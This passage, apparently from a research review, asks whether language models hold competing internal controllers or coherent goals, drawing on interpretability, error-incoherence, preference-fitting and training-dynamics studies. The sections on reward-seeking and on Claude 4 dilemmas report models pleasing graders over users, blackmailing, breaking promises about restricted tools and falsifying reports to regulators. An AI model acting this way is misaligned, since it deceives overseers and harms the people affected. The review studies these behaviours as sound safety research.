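*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examined such additions in seven models as they completed short pieces of code. A line that begins "print(str(str(123" needs three closing brackets. Each model had to choose between four tokens, for one, two, three or four closing brackets in a row. All seven always chose correctly when the line needed one or two brackets. Most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

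The researchers applied the final step separately to what each neuron and each *attention head*, a unit of an attention module, added, and checked which of the four tokens that addition favoured. CodeLlama-7b has 1,024 attention heads, and 34 of them favoured the correct token at least 70% of the time for at least one number of brackets. Only one head reached 70% for all four numbers. Its addition favoured the correct token almost every time, while the full model was right 96% of the time.

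A model can choose the wrong token even when one of its parts gets the answer right. Suppose the correct answer is three brackets. A reliable head adds 2 to the score for three, and five unreliable neurons each add 0.5 to the score for two. The totals are 2 for three brackets and 2.5 for two, so the model is 62% likely to choose two. If an experimenter multiplies the head's addition by 1.5, the total for three rises to 3, and the model is 62% likely to choose three.

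Rai and colleagues multiplied the additions made by the most reliable parts of each model by between 1.1 and 2. Some models went from 0% to around 100% correct without losing general coding ability. The same method raised one model's arithmetic accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

This is good evidence that parts of a language model push towards different tokens at the same time. The CodeLlama head is close to being a controller, because what it adds ranks the four tokens and an experimenter can strengthen it separately. But it sits near the top of the network, and its input is a list to which many other modules have already added, so it depends on them. It also differs from the unreliable parts only in its estimate of how many brackets are still open, so they resemble two estimates of the value of the same food, one of which is less accurate.

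*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) collects many other cases of parallel pathways. Some complement each other. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is about 92, and another works out from the last digits that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Others duplicate each other. In GPT-2, researchers searched twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, each time penalising the reuse of connections already found. They found several sets with little overlap.

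In other cases, one pathway outweighs another. Queloz and Beckmann describe a circuit that checks whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, whatever its subject. Other parts of the model respond to whether the statements are believable. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits.

This comes closer to a conflict between goals than the bracket example does, because the two pathways measure different things. Even with perfect information, they would give different results for the argument about apples, which is valid but has an absurd conclusion. However, this case doesn't show the model working to bring about believable statements, as it would if they were a goal. The plausibility pathway may just be a shortcut that usually helped to predict ordinary text, where sound arguments mostly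 have believable conclusions.

Queloz and Beckmann see no central mechanism that reconciles the contributions of a model's modules. Each module adds to the residual stream, and what it adds stays there unless a later module cancels it. So conflicts are settled mostly by adding the contributions together, as in many modular agents, but no engineer chooses the weights.

Modules in a language model add their outputs together, but later modules also respond to what earlier ones have written. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) studied competition between contributions to the residual stream in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. In one experiment, the researchers introduced two signals either at the same position in the text or at separate positions. In all 18 combinations of model, task and depth, the combined effect departed further from a simple sum when the signals shared a position. A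 list of what each module adds to the final scores therefore misses some of the ways modules strengthen or weaken one another.

The usual search for a circuit can also hide competing pathways, because researchers often average the importance of each connection over many examples of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that this averaging can blend several mechanisms into what looks like one circuit. Grouping the examples first, by which parts of the model mattered, revealed separate circuits. In one case, a circuit found from three-number problems also worked on two-number problems, but the circuit found from two-number problems worked only on those. The paper also cites earlier work that found three interacting mechanisms where others had identified one.

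These studies make it likely that language models contain many more parallel pathways than researchers have described. Most of the known pathways are alternative methods for the same task.

### What the experts in a mixture-of-experts model do

Many recent language models use a *mixture-of-experts* design, whose name suggests separate controllers. In these models, a layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A small network called the *router* scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring experts process it. The layer multiplies their outputs by weights based on the scores and adds the results to the residual stream. For example, if the router selects experts 3 and 5 out of eight and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the layer adds 0.7 times the output of expert 3 plus 0.3 times the output of expert 5.

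Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only some of the experts in a layer, mainly to save computation. Mixtral-8x7B uses a quarter of them for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 6%.

The router resembles the learning arbitrator that Simpkins and Isbell gave their simulated rabbit, since both choose a part to use without comparing the parts' proposals. But the rabbit's food learner had its own reward and could have controlled the rabbit by itself. An expert has no reward of its own, because one training objective shapes the router and all the experts. It also can't run the model alone, since it adds to the list in only one layer, for the tokens it receives, and the router chooses again at the next token. Two experts can write conflicting additions, as any two modules can, but the router doesn't give either one control of the model.

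The experts' specialities also have little to do with goals. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the text on which they had most effect, then tested the descriptions on new text. The experts specialised in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects such as biology.

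*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) also found no clear division of subjects between experts. Neurons that specialised in a subject were concentrated in a few experts, but neurons for different subjects overlapped. If a model learned two goals, the circuits for each might therefore be spread over many experts, and some experts might serve both. Switching off one expert would then be a poor way to remove a goal.

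### Neurons that predict success

The evidence so far concerns policies. A language model might also hold value estimates, even if it was never trained to produce them. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) reported signals of this kind in Llama 3 70B. *Temporal-difference learning* is the method that spread value along the corridor.

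Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a value estimate in models that were solving problems. They defined the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model will finish it correctly. To read this value from the residual stream at one layer, they trained a probe like those used to read plans in the Sokoban agent.

The training used temporal-difference errors. Suppose the probe estimates a 60% chance of success after one token and a 70% chance after the next. The error for that step is 0.1. If the answer ends there and is correct, the reward is 1 and the last error is 0.3. A discount factor extremely close to 1 barely changes these numbers. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the squared errors, without changing the language model.

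Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of its inputs. They call the remaining positions in the list *value neurons*. The top 1% in a model before reinforcement learning overlapped with the top 1% in two later versions of the same model far more than expected by chance, so reinforcement learning probably didn't create the value neurons.

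The signal is modest before the model starts to write. The score is how often the probe ranks a problem the model will solve above one it won't, so chance is 0.5. Value neurons scored 0.67 on average across four models and two tests. Question length alone scored 0.62, and in the smallest model it did better than the value neurons on both tests, so the probe may partly be detecting how hard a question looks. By the end of an answer, the probe's score was mostly above 0.8.

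### A readable value need not be a used one

Suppose the corridor agent always steps left, and its network holds the number of the square it is on. A probe could learn to turn that number into the value of the food, and would output 0.35 on square 10. But the probe would have calculated this value, not the agent, and changing it would not affect the agent's behavior, since the agent steps left everywhere. Xu and colleagues' probe is a two-layer network, so it too can compute things that the language model doesn't.

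Setting the value neurons to zero tests whether the model depends on them. In a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning, zeroing the top 1% in one layer at a time, for layers 2 to 5, reduced accuracy on the maths test MATH500 from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, and to 1.2% for one layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left average accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing the neurons used by a probe trained to predict the next token, instead of success, did no harm.

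They then tested the value neurons in layer 2 on other kinds of problem:

| Test | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy without value neurons (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 (reasoning) | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K (reasoning) | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| ARC (reasoning) | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions (recalling facts) | 27.2 | 24.2 |

These results show that the selected neurons carry something that reasoning needs. They don't show that this is the value estimate, because one neuron can carry several kinds of information and setting it to zero removes them all. The reasoning tests probably require longer answers too, which give a small disturbance more chances to cause a mistake. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They note that different training samples might lead a probe to select different neurons, and that some selected neurons may simply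 have unusually large values. In layer 2, they compared four other ways of choosing influential parts of the network, and none reduced MATH500 accuracy by more than 9.4 points.

A more informative experiment would slightly raise or lower the estimate while the model is partway through a solution. If the model uses the estimate to decide whether to continue, lowering it should make the model abandon its current approach more often, even when that approach is going well. Xu and colleagues suggest such targeted changes as a next step.

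They also found what they call *dopamine neurons*, which track changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. One neuron in layer 5 peaked when a model reached a key step in a proof or calculation and dipped when it made a mistake. The researchers used a probe on such neurons to choose the best of four candidate paragraphs at each stage. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice. This shows that the information is useful, but in this test the researchers' search procedure used it, not the models themselves.

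These signals estimate how well the current answer is going, as a critic does, and they concern only one reward, for a correct answer. Even if the model uses them, they aren't a second controller. To show competing value estimates, a study would need to find at least two such signals, for different outcomes, that sometimes favour different actions and can each change what the model does.

### Disagreement in written reasoning

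Reasoning models write out a long *chain of thought* before they answer, and it often reads like a conversation, with questions, objections and changes of mind. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models reason better because they simulate a debate between different perspectives.

To measure this, they collected chains of thought for 8,262 problems and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, count four behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them. A remark such as "Wait, that can't be right" counted as conflict. Gemini's counts of conflict agreed well with a human rater's, with a reliability of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

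The judge also estimated how many perspectives each text contained, assigned every word to one of them and filled in a short personality questionnaire for each. In one text about a chemistry problem, it found five perspectives, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. To test the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

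Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, shifted perspective more often than ordinary models that had learned to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Among texts of similar length on the same problems, R1's were 21 percentage points more likely to contain a shift than those of its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. QwQ's were 38 points more likely than its counterpart's to contain a shift and 29 points more likely to contain conflict between perspectives. The perspectives in the reasoning models' texts also varied more in personality and expertise.

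However, the debates used as a check actually had several speakers, so they don't show how many the judge would find in one person's notes while thinking aloud. That person might also write "Wait, that can't be right", and the judge would count it as a conflict.

Causal tests give better evidence that the conversational style matters. The researchers split the activity in one layer of a smaller model, trained to imitate R1, into 32,768 features. They picked one that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations, and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. All four conversational behaviours became more common, as did checking results and going back to try another approach. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

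Reinforcement learning can also produce the style without rewarding it. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. As its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, its texts contained more questions and answers, and more conflict. By step 120, the judge found two personas, one methodical and one that worked by trial and error.

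In another experiment, models first learned to imitate either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model that had imitated dialogues was right about 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the one that had imitated monologues. In a small Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. So the form of the reasoning affected how quickly the models improved, although a Qwen model that had imitated neither eventually caught up with the one that had imitated dialogues.

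These experiments show that raising objections helps a model solve problems, but they don't show that each perspective comes from its own controller. One network writes every line, and the surprise feature changed all four conversational behaviours at once. The perspectives also share the aim of finding the right answer. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the texts are a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

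The written text could still help resolve conflicts between pathways. Once a model has written an objection, every later token can depend on it, so a pathway that lost at one token may influence the outcome a paragraph later. If two perspectives did rest on separate circuits, suppressing one circuit should remove, for example, a methodical approach to problem-solving and leave one based on trial and error. Increasing surprise in general can't show that the circuits are separate.

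## Does further training make an agent's goals more coherent?

If a language model contained controllers with different goals, one might control the first attempt at a task and another the second, so the model's mistakes would vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' mistakes vary to find out whether advanced AI systems are likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", with actions that serve no goal. Other researchers have tracked the influence of one possible goal through a training run, or tested whether values learned in one setting carry over to others.

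### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues' measure is *error-incoherence*, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts, not from a consistent mistake. It relies on a standard way of splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely the results spread around their average. The score ranges from 0, for a model that makes the same mistake every time, to 1, for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

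Suppose the corridor agent should stop on square 10, but it stops on squares 12 and 16 equally often. Its average is 14, so the squared bias is 16. The variance is 4, which makes the total error 20 and the error-incoherence 4/20, or 0.2. After more training, the agent stops on squares 9 and 13 equally often. The squared bias is now 1 and the variance is still 4, so the total error has fallen to 5 but the error-incoherence has risen to 0.8. The agent has improved and is no more erratic than before. Its error-incoherence rose only because training reduced the bias without changing the variance.

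For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic measure of error, which they split into bias and variance. The error on each attempt is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the correct option. To find the bias, they average the logarithm of each option's probability across attempts, convert the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1, and take minus the logarithm of the result for the correct option. The variance is the average error minus the bias.

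If a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 80% on one attempt and 20% on the next, the average error is 0.92. The combined probabilities are 50% each, so the bias is 0.69, the variance is 0.22 and the score is 0.24. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, the score would be 0.70. The model's top answer changes equally often in both cases, so the score also depends on how confident the model is on each attempt.

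### The effect of longer reasoning

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all leading reasoning models in summer 2025, and the openly available Qwen3 family. They answered science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU and questions about AI safety. They also tried to fix software bugs from SWE-Bench, where the error depended on which of a program's tests their code passed. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

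They then sorted the questions by how much a model wrote, on average, before it answered. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher for questions that took more reasoning, or more actions in the software tasks. The relationship was almost identical across all sizes of Qwen3, although the larger models were more accurate. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, the answers also varied more in meaning when the reasoning was longer. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently on nearly every attempt.

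Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved performance on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives models more chance to notice mistakes and go back. This result makes it unlikely that extra reasoning always makes errors less consistent. An attempt may instead run long because something has already gone wrong.

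Averaging several attempts also helped. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. If the retrained corridor agent could average the stopping points of four attempts, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. But an agent that acts in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

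### The effect of model size

Model size had mixed effects on coherence. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions of varying difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty level, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy.

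In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably, like the corridor agent when its average stopping point moved from square 14 to square 11.

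The paper also includes a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. This is evidence about what people mean by "coherent", but only weak evidence about AI. People may call a company incoherent because it pursues many aims at once, even if it balances them well.

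Critics have argued that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three settings showed error-incoherence rising with intelligence. However, one of those two is the survey. Overall, larger models don't seem to reliably make more consistent mistakes, and Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship as inconsistent.

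### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

Many critics objected that this measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question would score 0. A model with a variance of 0.001 and almost no bias would score nearly 1, even though it would rarely be wrong. Neither score shows how well the system can carry out a long plan.

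The researchers accepted part of this criticism. They revised the paper and an accompanying blog post to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of a model's errors, not how many errors it makes or how consistent its successes are. One of them said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that they hadn't studied whether mistakes within one attempt are related. They still find a high score reassuring in one respect, because a model whose harmful actions differ from one attempt to the next is less likely to keep working towards a single harmful outcome.

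Others pointed out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can pursue long tasks, which seems to require coherence. Sohl-Dickstein replied that companies train their models to make fewer errors, and that this doesn't determine whether the remaining errors come from bias or variance. The corridor agent's error fell by three quarters while its error-incoherence quadrupled, which shows that reducing error doesn't always reduce error-incoherence.

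The objection about task difficulty is harder to answer. Comparing attempts at the same question rules out that long attempts score higher only because they belong to harder questions. But a question may have one wrong answer that a short argument can support and several others that need a long one. Short attempts would then tend to produce the same mistake and long attempts various mistakes, because of the question rather than growing disorder in the model. The similar accuracy of the two groups doesn't exclude this, because accuracy measures how often the models were wrong, not which wrong answers they could plausibly reach.

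### Varied mistakes without rival controllers

Even if longer reasoning does make a model's mistakes less consistent, competition between controllers may not be the cause. A language model draws each token at random from its probabilities, and one early token can change everything that follows. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also changed the example questions in the prompt between attempts.

Small random slips can explain why a model's answers vary more over longer attempts, even if it has one controller and one goal throughout. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a slip at each step, and every slip leads to a different wrong answer. About 40% of its 10-step attempts would contain at least one slip, compared with 92% of its 50-step attempts.

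An agent with rival controllers can also make consistent mistakes. The corridor agent whose food and water learners swap control every eight steps never reaches either end, and it follows the same path on every attempt. If its task was to reach the food, its error-incoherence is therefore 0, even though no sensible ranking of food and water explains its behaviour.

To tell noise from rival controllers, one could check whether choices within the same attempt are correlated. Suppose a model makes ten choices between speed and safety in each attempt, and picks each equally often overall. If every choice is an independent coin toss, all ten will match in only 0.2% of attempts. If there are two controllers, one favoring speed and the other safety, and the same one controls the whole attempt, all ten will match in nearly all attempts. Error-incoherence could be the same in both cases.

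An agent can also make a consistent mistake without having a wrong goal. A model that always names Chicago as the capital of Illinois has a bias, but it is probably just mistaken about the capital. The measure can therefore show how predictable an agent's failures are, but judging its goal coherence requires evidence about which outcomes it prefers.

### Fitting one ranking to stated preferences

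Researchers test this more directly by asking a model to choose between pairs of outcomes and then trying to fit one utility function to its choices. A common form of the test gives each outcome a number and sets the probability of choosing A over B to 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's number minus B's. If a model picks food over water 70% of the time, food's number is 0.85 higher than water's. If it picks water over salt 80% of the time, water's number is 1.39 higher than salt's. Food's number is then 2.23 higher than salt's, so the model should pick food over salt 90% of the time.

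If it actually does so 75% of the time, the ranking of food, water and salt still predicts the more frequent choice in all three pairs, but the probabilities don't fit. In the same way, one ranking could predict most choices in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* but prove inadequate in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, because the two results measure different things. A model can have a fairly stable order of preference and still weigh its considerations differently from one pair to the next.

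These fits provide little evidence about the effect of training. *AI Revealed Preferences* found fewer cycles in more capable models, but such models can differ in size, data and training method at once. More capable models may also understand the questions better, which would reduce cycles without changing any goal. To isolate the effect of training, researchers need to compare versions of a model from different stages of one training run.

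### When the training process becomes a goal

Hägele and colleagues expect one kind of bias to remain even in highly capable models. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between what its training rewards and what its designers intended. Better training can close the first gap and reduce variance, but it does not close the second. If the designers want the corridor agent to stop on square 10 but the reward is highest on square 12, a perfectly trained agent will stop on square 12 every time. Its error-incoherence will be 0 even though its goal is wrong.

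A language model might learn to aim for the reward process itself. In reinforcement learning, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores what the model writes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

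A capable model may discount claims in its prompt, so the researchers instead changed its beliefs by training it further on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks that described the grader as preferring a particular style of programming. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. Both do the same job, so a model has little reason to choose one over the other apart from the grader's preference.

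If a model read that graders reward comprehensions and began to use them, it might be trying to please the grader. But it might also suppose that users like comprehensions, or the articles might simply have brought comprehensions to mind. To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues paired the grader with an authority that wanted the opposite. This was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. They trained two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader wanted comprehensions and the other authority wanted loops, and the second copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is

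share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share of comprehensions when the other authority wants them.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points. The gap is 0 for a model that uses them 90% of the time regardless of what it has read, and negative for a model that follows the other authority.

The researchers applied this method to several stages of a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. The grader gap rose from the early stages to the late ones. For other pairs of authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero and changed much less. So reinforcement learning had not simply made the model more obedient to any authority it had read about.

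The effect extended beyond programming style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Whether the model had learned to believe the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task had little effect on the early version's honesty but a large effect on the late version's.

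### How far to trust the grader gap

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat its graders. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which fits Redwood's view that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On a set of short programming tasks, each model favoured the authority it had learned to flatter. The evidence was weaker for the model trained to flatter users, which didn't clearly prefer the user to the grader on three of four evaluations.

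The grader gap measures the influence of one possible goal, not coherence across all of a model's choices. A model would have a gap of 40 points if it followed the grader in 70% of its programs and the other authority in 30%, or if it followed the grader in 40% and ignored both authorities in the rest. Only the first model responds to both authorities, and even it may use a single rule to choose between them. The method also doesn't show why a model pleases its grader. Approval could be the model's final goal, or a way to keep some other goal from being changed.

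Still, this is better evidence about training than comparisons between different models, because it follows one model through one run. It is less clear whether other models would show the same trend. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will produce reward-seeking.

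### Why varied training favours general strategies

The variety of the training is one possible explanation for such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis by comparing reasoning about reward with behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning.

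The policy gradient formula suggests how this could happen. Training strengthens a strategy only when the agent uses it and earns a reward. If the learning rate and the reward are both 1, a strategy with a small probability *p* gains about *p* in score per attempt, on average. Each attempt multiplies its probability by about 1 + *p*, which lowers 1/*p* by about 1. A strategy therefore takes roughly 1/*p* attempts to become common, or about 100 if it starts at 1% and about 1,000 if it starts at 0.1%.

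Now suppose each environment has its own narrow trick, which starts at 1%, while a general strategy that starts at 0.1% works everywhere. Each trick improves only with practice in its own environment, but the general strategy improves with practice in any of them:

| Number of environments | Total attempts before the tricks become common | Total attempts before the general strategy becomes common | First to become common |
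| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | Trick |
| 5 | 500 | 1,000 | Tricks |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,000 | General strategy |

Once one strategy earns nearly all the available reward, the others have little left to gain. The general strategy reaches that point first if there are more than ten environments, because it started out ten times less likely than the tricks. Had it started out 100 times less likely, it would need more than 100. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is a straight line, and *Physics of RL* found an approximately straight boundary in its own model.

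This supports Chan's expectation that fewer proxy goals will survive as training becomes more varied. It also gives a reason for an agent to become more coherent, since one strategy replaces many separate tricks. But that strategy need not be reward-seeking. "Do what the user asks" also works wherever the grader rewards it, and it may start out far more likely than reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage only where graders reward something other than what users asked for. The simple calculation also assumes that every strategy earns the same reward and that practice in one environment fully carries over to the next. Neither is guaranteed in a real network.

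Training may also preserve several strategies. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to use different strategies from its earlier training data for different problems, instead of converging on one. This resembles learned arbitration. The strategies in these experiments were ways of solving problems, so keeping several need not reduce goal coherence. But if a model had picked up several goals from its earlier data, training might similarly teach it to pursue different goals in different situations.

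### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a problem of this kind. They generally behaved well in conversation but sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas where they acted as agents. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this mainly to gaps in safety training, the great majority of which then consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. They think that in unfamiliar agentic situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included many stories about dangerous AI.

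Some of the evidence points to values that depend on context. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less in one dilemma when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Adding tool descriptions to safety training conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas, even though the tools were useless for the users' requests. Shard theory, which ties goals to particular contexts, would predict such results. They also fit a simpler account, in which the model has a single idea of how Claude behaves but doesn't always recognise that it is supposed to be Claude.

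Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
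| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, although they closely resembled the test. The advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, even though in the advice the user had to decide what to do and the AI only discussed it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. A model drafted each answer, then rewrote it to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

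A low score on these dilemmas doesn't by itself show that the model has acquired stable values, so the researchers also ran a broader automated test covering many other situations. The model trained on advice did best on that test's overall measure of misbehaviour, while training on dilemmas like those in the first test did not reduce misbehaviour on the broader one. Two released models differed in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

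This kind of coherence, pursuing the same outcomes when circumstances change, is close to what makes something a goal. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of blackmail was weak evidence about its goals. The result for advice is stronger evidence, but it comes from one family of models, and the model may recognise that the dilemmas in the tests are fictional.

Training on explicit descriptions of a character can also affect behaviour in situations the descriptions don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, and alignment continued to improve. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to erode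 a model's earlier values. The o3 run that favoured the grader contained no safety training, so the two results may reflect what each company's training rewarded.

A model can also learn values from documents without showing them in its later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a Model Spec, a description of how a model should behave, before teaching them by example. Two models that learned from identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the Model Spec they had read about. For example, one model might read that an AI should obey the law, and another that it should protect its employer's reputation. Both could then learn to refuse every bribe in training, but they may act differently when their employer breaks the law and asks them to keep it quiet.

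## What would internal conflict look like in behaviour?

Training can leave an agent with goals that depend on the situation, and outsiders usually see only its actions. Four kinds of behaviour might suggest that controllers are competing, but each also has an innocent explanation:

| Behaviour | How competing controllers could produce it | How a single controller could produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
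| Idling between two goals | Each controller expects to get its own way later | The agent can't reach either goal or hasn't found it |
| Long runs of one goal with sudden switches | Control passes from one controller to another | Doing one thing at a time saves effort, or the agent's alertness changes |
| Choices that reverse with context or delay | The controllers' weights change, or the controllers discount the future differently | The outcomes are worth more in some contexts, or the agent doubts that delayed rewards will arrive |
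| Pursuit of an outcome that has lost its value | A habit controls the action although a planner would choose differently | The agent doesn't know about the loss or wants the outcome for another reason |

The cause of idling is fairly easy to check by removing one goal. An agent stuck in an attractor between two goals should then move immediately, because nothing opposes the remaining goal's controller, but an agent that can't find its way will stay lost. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues first gave their language model agent standard ability tests, because consistent failure may reflect limited ability instead of a missing goal.

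Preferences that reverse with delay need a more careful test. Two equally weighted controllers with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 take 1 unit of reward now over 1.4 units a step later, but prefer to wait when both rewards are five steps further away. A single controller that doesn't discount could make the same choices if it is unsure how likely a promised reward is to survive each step of delay, and assigns equal probability to that chance being 0.9 or 0.5. Its calculations would then be identical to those of the two controllers.

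An observer can see the difference by following one agent through the wait. After five steps with both rewards still available, the single controller assigns 95% probability to the higher survival rate, so it values the later reward at about 1.23 and keeps waiting. The two controllers with fixed weights stop waiting and take the smaller reward. Switching during one wait is therefore better evidence of conflict than making different choices in separate tests.

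### Hungry and thirsty mice

The best evidence on long runs and sudden switches comes from animals with two real needs. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) kept mice short of both food and water, then let them choose between the two. They fixed each mouse's head in front of two equally accessible spouts, one for salted liquid food and one for water. One smell signalled that both rewards were available, and the mouse got whichever it licked for first. On a third of trials, a different smell signalled no reward. Mice completed hundreds of trials in a session and stopped when they were full.

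The 15 mice made the same choice many times in a row and then switched abruptly, rather than choosing at random on each trial. The lengths of these runs fitted a process with about a 6% chance of switching after each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. The mice didn't satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, as they would if one had priority, or even out the two needs and then alternate regularly, as they would if they always served the more urgent one.

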